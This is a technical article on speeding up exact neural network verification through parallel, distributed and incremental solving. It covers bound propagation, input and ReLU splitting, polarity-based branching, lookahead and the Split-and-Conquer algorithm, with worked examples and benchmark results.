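# Parallel, distributed and incremental solving of neural network verification queries

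## What an exact verifier does and where time can be saved

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, or finding an input there on which it does not. Testing can only find such failures, since a test set is finite and the region usually contains infinitely many inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 small networks takes five numbers describing an aircraft and a nearby intruder and issues an advisory, such as a turn or "clear of conflict". In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved, for instance, that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. The other common example is an image classifier, where changing each pixel of a given picture by at most ε should not alter the label.

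An exact verifier answers such questions with certainty, but it may take very long. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of α,β-CROWN, that year's winning tool, on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers trained to be robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, 2,994 remained unanswered, including 14% of the questions about the worst network. A single question can take days. Parallel, distributed and incremental solving aim to get the same answers sooner, and whether they succeed depends on what the verifier spends its time on.

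### Networks, queries and answers

A ReLU network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights and adds constants, z = Wx + b, then replaces every negative entry of z with zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which the output layer usually omits. A neuron has two phases. It is *active* if its z is at least zero, and outputs z unchanged, or *inactive* if z is negative, and outputs zero. Apart from the choice of phases, the network is linear.

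A *query* consists of a network f, an input region and a forbidden output condition. Linear inequalities usually describe the region and the condition. The verifier checks whether some input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. If such an input exists, the answer is SAT (for "satisfiable") and the verifier returns the input as a counterexample. Otherwise the answer is UNSAT, which means the property holds. For the picture above, the region is the set of all pictures within ε of the original, and the forbidden condition is that some other label scores at least as high as the right one.

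A *complete* verifier, given enough time, answers every query of its class correctly, while an *incomplete* one may answer "unknown". The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple incomplete verifier, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the output, and answers "unknown" if neither settles the query. It scored 665 points in the regular track, against 2,344 for α,β-CROWN. Complete verifiers also leave queries open when they run out of time, but more time or hardware can turn those timeouts into answers, whereas SuperSimple has no further steps to run.

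"Exact" here refers to arithmetic on real numbers. Computers run networks in floating point, which rounds, so the results can differ from those of real arithmetic very close to the boundary of a property. The competition's organisers therefore re-ran every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. Counterexamples that met the output condition only to within 10⁻⁴ still earned full points, but could not overturn another tool's UNSAT result.

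### Bounds on a small network

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, two neurons a and b, and one output y:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

y = −a − b

The property is y > −5, so the query is whether any input gives y ≤ −5. A person may notice that y equals −|x₁ + x₂| and cannot fall below −4, but a verifier has to establish by computation that no such input exists.

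Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of *bound propagation*, takes the least computation. It passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, and so does its negative. The ReLUs replace negative values with 0, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and y lies between −8 and 0. Since −8 is below −5, these bounds don't prove the property. They don't reveal a violation either, because y = −8 would require a and b to both equal 4, which no input achieves. The lower bound is this loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent.

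Both neurons here are *unstable*, meaning that the lower bound l on the neuron's input is negative and the upper bound u is positive, so the bounds don't determine its phase. If l were zero or more, the neuron would be active throughout the region and output its input unchanged, and if u were zero or less, it would output zero throughout. In either case the neuron would be stable and therefore linear over the region, which adds no difficulty.

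Better bounds exist. The usual ones, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out, enclose the bent graph of an unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), so ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower one is αz, for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, with l = −4 and u = 4, the upper lines give

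a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2

b ≤ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2

Adding them gives a + b ≤ 4, hence y ≥ −4, and the query is UNSAT with no search at all.

That case is lucky, because on larger networks the gap between the lines and the true graph can leave the final bound too loose to decide the query. Bounds that treat several neurons jointly are tighter but take more computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) applies them to only a few selected neurons, and its version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries on small image networks than the ordinary version. At some point, though, even tighter bounds fail to decide the query, and the verifier has to split it.

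### Splitting by phase and by input range

If the verifier has only the interval bound of −8 and must continue, one option is *ReLU splitting*. This divides the problem into two parts and fixes an unstable neuron, such as neuron a, as active in one part and inactive in the other.

- If a is active, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The input of b is the negative of that sum, so b is zero, and y = −(x₁ + x₂), which is at least −4. This part is UNSAT.
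- If a is inactive, then x₁ + x₂ < 0 and a is zero. Now b = −(x₁ + x₂), which is at most 4, so y is again at least −4. This part is UNSAT too.

The resulting tree has a root and two leaves. Fixing one neuron settles the other without another split, provided that the bounding step uses the new constraint on x₁ + x₂.

The other option is *input splitting*, which divides the range of an input variable. Splitting the range of x₁ in half and then the range of x₂ produces the following tree, with plain interval bounds at each node.

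| Subproblem | x₁ + x₂ | a at most | b at most | y at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole region | −4 to 4 | 4 | 4 | −8 | split on x₁ |
| x₁ ≤ 0 | −4 to 2 | 2 | 4 | −6 | split on x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −4 to 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | UNSAT |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 | UNSAT |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | −2 to 4 | 4 | 2 | −6 | split on x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 | UNSAT |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | UNSAT |

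This takes seven nodes instead of three. Both neurons are still unstable in two of the four leaves, but this does not matter because the bound on y is already good enough.

The small example happens to favour ReLU splitting. In practice, the better choice depends heavily on the number of inputs. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues found in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) that input splitting does reasonably well on networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. An image network may have thousands of inputs, and splitting the range of one pixel then fixes hardly any neurons.

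Both trees come from a procedure called *branch and bound*. Each node is a *subproblem*, meaning the original query plus the constraints added by the splits above it.

1. Take an open subproblem and compute bounds for it.
2. If the bounds rule out the forbidden outputs, mark it UNSAT. Nothing below it needs exploring, and the search has *pruned* that branch.
3. If some concrete input in it violates the property, answer SAT and stop.
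4. Otherwise split it and add the parts to the open ones.

When no open subproblem remains, the answer is UNSAT. The record of the splits can be worth keeping as a "specification tree" in case the network later changes.

Splitting also turns incomplete bounds into a complete verifier. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that completeness is certain once the search has split every unstable neuron. All phases are then fixed, so the network is linear on the remaining region, and a linear program (finding a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities) decides the query there. Input splitting has no such endpoint, since a range can always be halved again. Wu and colleagues pass the parts to a solver that is itself complete.

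### Why the parts decide the whole

A query is UNSAT exactly when all its parts are UNSAT, and SAT as soon as one part is SAT. The parts together cover the whole region, so any violating input of the original query lies in at least one of them. Conversely, a violating input found in a part also lies in the original region, because splitting only adds constraints. Parts can safely overlap, as they do on the line x₁ = 0 in the table, but if they leave a gap, the verifier could miss a violating input there and wrongly report UNSAT. Wu and colleagues state as a theorem that dividing a query preserves correctness if the partition is exhaustive and the solver that handles the parts is sound and complete.

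A verifier can answer UNSAT only after ruling out a counterexample in every leaf, but it can answer SAT as soon as it finds one in any leaf. If the property in the example were y > −3, the input (2, 2) would violate it, because y = −4 there. That input lies in the part where a is active, so a verifier that starts with that part can stop without searching the other.

No part needs the result of another, either. This is what allows several workers to take them on at the same time.

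### How large the search can get

With u unstable neurons there are up to 2^u combinations of phases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it could have up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations, which is too many to enumerate. In the small example, the four combinations immediately shrink to two because both neurons can be active only on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and they can never both be inactive. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four ReLUs, and hence 16 combinations, in which the search finishes after nine nodes, five of them leaves. Katz and colleagues likewise found that they could ignore many of the ReLUs in their search on ACAS Xu. Most of this reduction comes from good bounds, though the order of the splits also matters.

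Deciding queries on ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no known algorithm answers every query in time polynomial in its size. Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

The hardness half of the proof turns 3SAT puzzles into networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a short version. A 3SAT puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or r". With true as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) equals 1 if this clause is satisfied and 0 if it is not. A second expression, ReLU(p − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − p) − 0.5, is zero only if p is exactly 0 or 1. The query requires the second expression to be zero for every variable, and the first to add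 up to the number of clauses when summed over all clauses. It is SAT exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The other half shows that a SAT answer is quick to check. The 2017 argument relied on guessing a violating input, but did not show that one of manageable length always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of each ReLU, which leaves a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the phases, and with a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, the problem is polynomial. Restricting the network's shape does not make the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide.

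### Measuring the time saved

A *worker* is a core, process, machine or cloud function that solves subproblems. *Wall-clock time* is the time a user waits for the answer. *CPU time* is processor time summed over all workers. *Speedup* is the baseline's time divided by the new method's time on the same queries. It means little without knowing what the baseline was and whether the times are wall-clock or CPU times.

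A hypothetical example from Wu and colleagues shows why. Splitting a query on one neuron yields parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, while splitting on another yields parts that take 150 and 160 seconds. Both splits use 310 seconds of CPU time, but with two workers the first finishes in 300 seconds and the second in 160. Compared with one worker solving the same two parts in turn, the wall-clock speedups are 1.03 and 1.94. But if the original query would have taken 200 seconds unsplit, the second split gives a speedup of only 1.25, and the first is slower than not splitting. Such a case is plausible, since Wu and colleagues observed that many splits produce a part about as hard as the original query, or harder.

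Averages also need careful reading. Ugare and colleagues report speedups of up to 43 times for their method of re-verifying a changed network, but the geometric mean on their image classifiers is 2.4 times. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) counts every query that exceeds the one-hour limit as taking one hour, so its averages understate the time needed to solve all the queries. When a method reuses an earlier run, the reported speedup also depends on whether the comparison includes the time that run took.

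### Three ways to save time

Apart from better bounds and better splits, there are three ways to get an answer sooner.

- **Divide the work.** This applies when a single query is hard and several workers are free to take parts of it.
- **Choose the solver.** This applies when several tools or settings are available and their times on the same query differ widely, whether one picks a single solver in advance or runs a few side by side.
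- **Reuse earlier work.** This applies when the query belongs to a series in which the region, the property or the network changes only a little from one query to the next.

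## Dividing one query into parts

Dividing a query into parts that together cover it preserves the answer, but many divisions take longer to solve than the undivided query. The solver has to recompute bounds for every part, so splitting saves time only if the parts are easier than the original query and keep the workers busy. A splitting strategy therefore has to specify whether to split the range of an input or the phase of a neuron, and which input or neuron to split.

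### What makes a cut useful

For the division to be correct, the parts must together contain every violating input. They need not cover the whole region, so a verifier can discard any piece it has already proved safe. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) does this in the verifier CORA. After each split, CORA works backwards from the forbidden outputs to find constraints that every violating input must satisfy, and uses them to shrink the part. On ACAS Xu, this reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 and the longest run from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, even though the slowest single iteration took more than twice as long.

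A part has all its parent's constraints plus some of its own, so facts the solver has learned about the parent stay true in the part. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses this to avoid repeating work.

The other two criteria, ease and balance, concern time. With either of the two splits from Wu and colleagues, into parts that take 10 and 300 seconds or 150 and 160 seconds, a third worker would help only if the slower part could be divided further. In general, n workers need at least as long as the hardest part takes, which better balance reduces, and at least 1/n of the total time, which is smaller when the parts are easier.

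These can conflict. Suppose a third cut gave parts of 10 and 200 seconds. For a single worker it would be the best of the three, with a total of 210 seconds against 310. With two workers it would take 200 seconds, and the balanced cut would be faster, at 160. A branching rule that works well in a single-core search is therefore not necessarily a good rule for dividing work among several workers.

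### Cutting the range of an input

The simplest rule is to halve the widest input range. If x₁ lies between −2 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, the verifier cuts x₂ at 0. α,β-CROWN still offers this rule. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls it "naive branching" and warns that cuts along different inputs can improve the bound by very different amounts.

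Width is a poor guide to which input to split when the inputs differ in influence. For example, if a neuron has input z = 10x₁ + x₂, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 4, the range of z has width 14. Halving the range of x₂, the wider input, reduces that width to 12, while halving the range of x₁ reduces it to 9. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, therefore uses gradients to estimate how strongly each input affects the output. An early version of Marabou instead sampled the network repeatedly, which took considerable computation. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, Wu and colleagues found either rule adequate.

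With hundreds of inputs, no choice of input to split helps much. According to a formula in *BernBRS* (2026), if one input accounts for a share S of the width of a neuron's range, halving that input's range multiplies the width by about 1 − S/2. The shares add up to one, so with d equally influential inputs, each share is 1/d and one cut removes only about 1/(2d) of the width. That is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for the 784 inputs of a 28 × 28 image.

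A change of 0.06% will rarely determine an unstable neuron's phase. The verifier would have to cut every input once to halve the width in every part, which makes 2⁵ = 32 parts for ACAS Xu and 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for the image. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced ReluVal's successor Neurify, noted that cutting inputs becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows.

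### Cutting at a neuron

ReLU splitting always fixes one neuron, however many inputs the network has, but it needs a bounding method that uses the added constraint. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that ordinary linear bound propagation treats each neuron independently and cannot propagate a constraint such as z ≥ 0. A split may therefore leave the bounds on the other neurons as loose as before. β-CROWN solves this by building the split constraints into the bounds.

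The next problem is which neuron to take. Solving both parts for every candidate would answer the query many times over, so Wu and colleagues proposed a cheap estimate. Let a and b be the lower and upper bounds on an unstable neuron's input, with a < 0 < b. The neuron's *polarity* is

p = (a + b)/(b − a).

The value of p lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 when the bounds are symmetric around zero. The active part keeps a fraction b/(b − a) = (1 + p)/2 of the neuron's input range.

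| Bounds on the input | Polarity | Active part keeps | Inactive part keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | 0/8 = 0 | 0 to 4 (50%) | −4 to 0 (50%) |
| −2 to 18 | 16/20 = 0.8 | 0 to 18 (90%) | −2 to 0 (10%) |
| −10 to 1 | −9/11 ≈ −0.82 | 0 to 1 (9%) | −10 to 0 (91%) |

Splitting on the second neuron gives the inactive part a narrow range, which usually leads to tight bounds elsewhere and an easy proof. The active part keeps 90% of the range and is likely to be almost as hard as the original query. This is the split whose parts take 10 and 300 seconds. The third neuron has the same problem with the phases reversed. Splitting on the first neuron halves the range in both parts, so both have a fair chance of becoming easier.

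Polarity is only a rough estimate of difficulty, because it is computed from one neuron's input range and ignores the rest of the network. A small example from Swisa and Katz happens to show how it can mislead. The inputs are x₁, between −1 and 1, and x₂, between 0 and 1. One neuron receives 2x₁, the other receives x₁ − x₂, and the output is y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The query is whether y can be −0.5 or less. The first neuron has polarity 0, which suggests an even split. But if it is inactive, x₁ is at most 0, so the second neuron is also inactive and y = 0, which makes that part immediately UNSAT. In the active part, the second neuron is still unstable. The split helps a single worker because it eliminates half of the problem, but it leaves a second worker with nothing to do.

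The neuron's position also matters. A neuron in the first hidden layer can affect all later layers, so fixing it can tighten many bounds. Fixing one in the last hidden layer helps forward bound propagation much less. Wu and colleagues therefore choose the neuron with polarity closest to 0 among the first k% of unfixed neurons, counted from the input side, with k set to 5. On an ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unfixed, this leaves 15 candidates, all in the first layer.

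Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, extended the rule to neurons that output −1 for a negative input and 1 otherwise. They tested it on 500 queries about a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, using eight cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds. With everything else the same, Marabou solved 458 queries with polarity-based splitting and 218 when it halved the input domain instead.

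### Removing lopsided neurons in advance

Some networks contain many neurons whose phase splits would divide the query unevenly. Wu and colleagues handle these neurons before dividing the query, using a procedure they call *iterative propagation*.

1. Take an unfixed neuron and choose the phase with the smaller range, which is probably the easier one.
2. Add that phase to the query as a constraint, and run the solver under a short time limit.
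3. If the answer is UNSAT, fix the neuron in the other phase for good.
4. If time runs out, leave the neuron unfixed and go on to the next.
5. After trying all of them, start again with those that remain, and stop when a whole pass fixes nothing.

This keeps the answer correct because the two phases together cover the query, so once the solver has ruled out one phase, any violating input must lie in the other. A SAT answer in step 2 would settle the whole query, but Wu and colleagues ignore this case because they saw it only on very easy queries.

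Splitting on the earlier neuron with bounds −2 and 18 would give one worker a trivial part and the other nearly the whole query. Iterative propagation instead solves the trivial part in a second or two, leaving one query with one fewer unstable neuron. That neuron is no longer a candidate for splitting, so later splits are more likely to be balanced. Each fixed neuron can tighten the bounds on others, so a second pass may fix neurons that the first could not. Different workers can try different neurons at the same time.

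Trials that run out of time waste CPU time, since they yield nothing. With 300 unfixed neurons and a limit of two seconds per trial, one pass takes up to 600 seconds of CPU time, or 75 seconds on eight cores. The solver needs far less time than this to solve an easy query. Three SAT queries on one ACAS Xu property took 10 seconds in total with input splitting alone, and 91 seconds with iterative propagation added.

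With a longer time limit per neuron, iterative propagation fixes more neurons, but with diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues varied the limit on 120 queries, with 32 cores each, and found that raising it above eight seconds did not reduce total time any further. In their main experiment, the version with iterative propagation had solved fewer queries than the version without it until about 500 seconds into the run, and more after that. Iterative propagation is therefore worth trying on queries that remain unsolved after a few minutes of ordinary solving.

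### The experiment behind these rules

Wu and colleagues tested all of this in 2020 on 680 queries from three sources:

- **ACAS Xu**, with 180 queries: four properties on each of the 45 networks.
- **TinyTaxiNet**, with 200 queries about two networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image of 2,048 or 128 pixels.
- **MNIST**, with 300 queries about three classifiers of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs and between 100 and 400 ReLUs.

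Each query had a one-hour wall-clock limit. The sequential version of Marabou ran on one core, while Neurify and all the other configurations had eight. The "combined" version in the table splits on inputs for ACAS Xu and on neurons for the other benchmarks, and adds iterative propagation. It also uses the sign of the polarity to decide which phase to search first. If the polarity is positive, it starts with the active phase, which has the wider range and so is more likely to contain a violating input.

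| Queries solved | Sequential, 1 core | Input splitting | ReLU splitting | Combined | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, UNSAT | 101 | 130 | 125 | 131 | 133 |
| ACAS Xu, SAT | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 39 |
| TinyTaxiNet, UNSAT | 141 | 110 | 147 | 149 | 146 |
| TinyTaxiNet, SAT | 34 | 34 | 34 | 35 | 35 |
| MNIST, UNSAT | 140 | 78 | 181 | 185 | 153 |
| MNIST, SAT | 11 | 19 | 22 | 29 | 27 |

On the UNSAT queries from MNIST, eight cores with input splitting proved 78 properties, little more than half as many as one core without splitting. Input splitting also did worse on TinyTaxiNet, with 110 against 141. When the parts are no easier than the original query, splitting adds more work than eight cores can make up for. On the SAT queries from MNIST, where a single part can settle the query, input splitting still solved 19, compared with 11 for the sequential solver.

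ReLU splitting had no such collapse, and it helped most on the hardest networks. It raised the number of UNSAT answers from 73 to 80 on the MNIST classifier with 100 ReLUs, and from 30 to 55 on the one with 400. These gains reflect both the splitting and seven additional cores. The two ways of splitting can be compared more directly, since both used the same hardware.

On ACAS Xu, input splitting finished slightly ahead of ReLU splitting, 130 to 125. The whole difference comes from a single property, on which the sequential solver completed 17 proofs, ReLU splitting 37 and input splitting 42. On two of the other properties, all three configurations solved every query, so their times can be compared on identical sets. The UNSAT queries for these two properties took the sequential solver 18,254 and 6,689 seconds of wall-clock time, and input splitting 4,900 and 1,468 seconds. These are speedups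 of 3.7 and 4.6 on eight cores, so the parallel runs used roughly twice as much processor time as the sequential ones.

Neurify splits eagerly. On ACAS Xu, it repeatedly divides the input region and quickly computes bounds on each piece, while Marabou divides a part only if it hasn't solved it within a time limit. Where eager splitting worked, it was much faster. Neurify took 1,438 seconds in total for 133 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu, while the combined version of Marabou took 53,717 seconds for 131. But Neurify solved very few queries of any kind after the first 1,500 seconds, and it solved fewer of the UNSAT queries from MNIST, 153 to Marabou's 185.

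Wu and colleagues suggest that the number of pieces grows exponentially and eventually overwhelms the eager approach. That may well be right for ACAS Xu, but it can't fully explain the digit results. On the digit networks, Neurify relies on external solvers for neurons with loose bounds, and its symbolic bounds become slower to compute and weaker as the networks get deeper. The two tools differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle when to split. It does suggest using them together, because a hypothetical solver that always picked the faster of the two would have solved many more queries than Marabou alone.

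The method began with these experiments. Their running times are out of date because Marabou has since replaced Reluplex, which solved the individual parts, with a faster procedure. The finding that the number of inputs determines where to split the query still holds.

### How current tools choose

Marabou turned that finding into a default. Its parallel mode splits on inputs if there are at most ten of them and on neurons otherwise, according to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024). The 2020 experiment gives little support for the exact threshold, because it included networks with 5 inputs and with 128 or more but none in between. For a network with 20 or 50 inputs, it would be sensible to try both kinds of split on a few queries. Iterative propagation is still available as one of seven ways to tighten bounds, but by default Marabou runs a linear bound propagation at every node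 of the search, which takes much less computation.

Other tools divide queries in similar ways, according to their developers' descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, can split either, and CORA, which came fourth, splits both within one search.

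A tool that can either halve an input range or split an unstable neuron at zero at every node needs a common measure to compare the two. CORA uses the gradient of the size of the computed output set. Koller and colleagues argue that the gradient of the network itself is the wrong measure, because an input can strongly affect the output even when splitting its range would not tighten the bounds.

*BernBRS*, a tool for networks with polynomial activations, uses an explicit formula to choose between splitting a neuron's range and splitting an input's. Halving a neuron's range removes about three quarters of the looseness that the neuron contributes to the final bound. Halving the range of an input with share S removes a fraction 1 − (1 − S/2)² of the looseness that every neuron contributes. The tool computes both scores and makes the better split, with no threshold for the number of inputs.

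Applying the formula to the sizes of the 2020 networks gives a rough estimate of how the balance shifts, if all inputs and all neurons count equally. With 5 inputs and 300 neurons, one input cut removes 19% of the looseness and one neuron cut removes 0.25%. With 784 inputs and 200 neurons, an input cut removes 0.13% and a neuron cut removes 0.38%. However, the formula was not made for ReLUs. For the smaller TinyTaxiNet network, with 128 inputs and 176 ReLUs, it predicts that an input cut removes more than a neuron cut (0.78% against 0.43%), but in the experiment ReLU splitting solved 58 of that network's UNSAT queries and input splitting solved 47.

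### Choosing a neuron by its effect

Recent work on ReLU splitting tries to replace polarity with a closer estimate of a split's effect. One approach starts from why the last bound failed. The failed bound yields an input at which the relaxed network, which replaces each unstable ReLU with two bounding lines, appears to violate the property. If the real network satisfies the property at that input, at least one neuron's lines must be too far from its true graph there.

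*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* illustrates this with two neurons that affect the output equally. The first has bounds −2 and 18, and its input at the suspicious point is 8. The upper line there has height 9 and the true output is 8, a gap of 1. The second has bounds −4 and 4 and an input of 0, where the line has height 2 and the true output is 0, a gap of 2. The second neuron therefore causes twice the error, although its range is less than half as wide. Polarity would also choose the second neuron, which scores 0 against the first's 0.8, but only by coincidence, since the score does not depend on where the bound failed.

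The results vary with the network. On one deep image classifier, the new rule used 8 branches on average, while BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound, used 1,699. The average time fell only from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds, because at least half of the queries needed no branching. On a wider network, the average number of branches rose from 33,533 with BaBSR to 52,884 with the new rule, and the time rose from 25.2 to 30.9 seconds. A few very hard queries caused these increases, and the new rule was at least as fast on most of the others.

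Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning on past queries about the same networks to train a program that chooses which neuron to split on. On 170 ACAS Xu queries with a one-hour limit, Marabou solved 147 with the learned rule, 145 with BaBSR and 143 with polarity. Polarity is a one-line formula from 2020, while the learned rule needed about two hours of training. The experiment gives little evidence about how to divide work, however, because all the rules shared the same first three splits, which would create the parts for different workers.

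### Looking ahead before cutting

The most direct way to find out whether a split is balanced is to try it. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for a short list of neurons. For each neuron, the verifier simulates the split, propagates bounds in both parts, and then simulates a further split inside each part. It scores the result and restores its earlier state. Finally, it carries out the split with the best score.

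In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons become fixed. If a split fixes a neurons in one part and b in the other, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores 9/11 (about 0.8), while one that fixes five on each side scores 25/11 (about 2.3). Both fix ten neurons in total, but the even split scores higher because the numerator is the product of the two counts. A split that fixes no neurons in one part scores zero, however many it fixes in the other. With deeper simulations, the verifier applies the same formula at each level, working up from the leaves.

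This score measures balance across the network, whereas polarity infers it from the range of a single neuron. In the example from Swisa and Katz, where one part was trivial despite a polarity of 0, simulating even one split would have revealed the imbalance. Simulation takes time, so Davis and colleagues simulate only ten candidates in Marabou, and only on the top five levels of the search tree, where a bad split does the most harm. Below that, the verifier returns to a faster rule.

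On an easy query, the lookahead still wasted time, increasing the total from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard one, it cut the total from 538 to 66 seconds, including seven seconds for the lookahead itself. With four cores and 30 minutes per query, the overall results depended on the benchmark. On 235 queries about patterns of neuron activation, adding lookahead to Marabou with BaBSR raised the number solved from 30 to 47. On 120 queries about networks used in computer systems, it raised the number from 82 to 94 with Marabou's own branching rule but made no difference with BaBSR. On digit classifiers, the change ranged from three fewer queries solved to eleven more, out of 500.

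α,β-CROWN already had a simple form of lookahead, which simulates one level of splitting for each candidate. Going to two levels for the first five rounds shortened the average time on solved queries by between 4% and 22% on six sets of image classifiers, but solved only two more queries in total. The extra simulation makes less difference when the existing rule already tests its choices.

Lookahead can also fix neurons while it simulates splits. Suppose that the verifier simulates a split on one neuron and finds that the input of another is at least 0.5 if the first is active and at least 0.2 if it is inactive. One of the two phases must hold, so the second neuron's input is at least 0.2, and the verifier can fix it as active. Iterative propagation gains information only when it refutes a phase, whereas lookahead can use bounds that hold in both parts. On the queries about computer systems,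 this step reduced the average time from 148 to 115 seconds. Davis and colleagues did not use it in α,β-CROWN, whose bounding method can produce looser bounds on a part than on the whole query.

They measured how long each verifier took to finish its search, not how evenly the parts would have divided the work among separate workers. The simulated splits come at the top of the tree, so they are natural places to divide a query, but their benefit for parallel solving is only inferred from the scoring rule. That benefit also matters less if the verifier can divide a slow part again while it runs.

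## Assigning the parts to workers

The simplest way to use four workers is to cut the query into four parts and give one to each. If the parts, A to D, take 10, 20, 25 and 240 seconds, three workers finish within 25 seconds and then sit idle while the fourth runs for more than three minutes longer. The query takes 240 seconds, but would take about 74 if the work were spread evenly.

A better branching rule has limited benefit, because nobody knows how hard a part is until a solver has tried it. One remedy is to cut the query into far more parts than there are workers, so that a worker that finishes early can take another, but the number of parts then needs tuning. The verifier ERAN, for instance, split the input region of one ACAS Xu property into 6,300 pieces before starting, and took 318 seconds to prove the property. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration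 for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, took 88 seconds with a method that divides the problem as it runs. They also point out that the 318 seconds exclude any time spent choosing the number 6,300.

### Split-and-Conquer

Marabou's parallel mode divides a part again only if the solver fails to finish it within a time limit. Wu and colleagues call the algorithm Split-and-Conquer, after Cube-and-Conquer, a method for very hard problems in Boolean logic. It takes the query and four numbers: the initial number of parts N₀, the first time limit T₀, the number N of pieces into which it cuts a part that runs out of time, and the factor F by which the limit then grows.

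1. Divide the query into N₀ parts and put each in a queue with the limit T₀.
2. Take a part from the queue and run the solver on it for at most its limit t.
3. If the solver finds a violating input, answer SAT and stop.
4. If the part is UNSAT, drop it.
5. If time runs out, divide the part into N pieces and put each in the queue with the limit t × F.
6. Go back to step 2. When no parts are left, answer UNSAT.

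Any number of workers can carry out steps 2 to 5 at once. Raising the time limit keeps the search from dividing forever, because the pieces eventually get enough time to be solved.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues set N₀ to the number of processors, N to 4 and F to 1.5. They set T₀ to one second for every ten neurons, which gives 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network with its 300 neurons. With these settings and four workers, the query above runs as follows, using invented times. The pieces of D take 240 seconds in total, the same as D itself.

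| Time | What happens | Parts without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The workers start on A, B, C and D, with a limit of 30 s | 4 |
| 10 to 25 s | A, B and C are UNSAT, and three workers wait | 1 |
| 30 s | D runs out of time and becomes D1 to D4, with a limit of 45 s | 4 |
| 60 to 70 s | D1 is UNSAT after 30 s, D2 and D3 after 40 s | 1 |
| 75 s | D4 runs out of time and becomes four pieces, with a limit of 67.5 s | 4 |
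| 105 to 110 s | The four pieces are UNSAT after 30, 30, 35 and 35 s | 0 |

The wall-clock time falls from 240 to 110 seconds. CPU time rises from 295 to 370 seconds, because the two runs that hit their limits used 75 seconds and produced nothing. The workers also spent a total of 60 seconds waiting for D and D4 to time out.

With a shorter first limit, the algorithm would have divided D sooner, but a limit of 10 seconds would also have interrupted B and C, which needed only another 10 and 15 seconds. A small T₀, a small F and a large N all make the algorithm divide more. With an infinite T₀ it never divides again, which is equivalent to the fixed division.

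### How much the timeouts waste

Wu and colleagues prove that if N is at most N₀, fewer than 1/N of the solver calls on an UNSAT query time out and are wasted. In the example, 2 of 12 calls timed out, which is below the limit of one in four.

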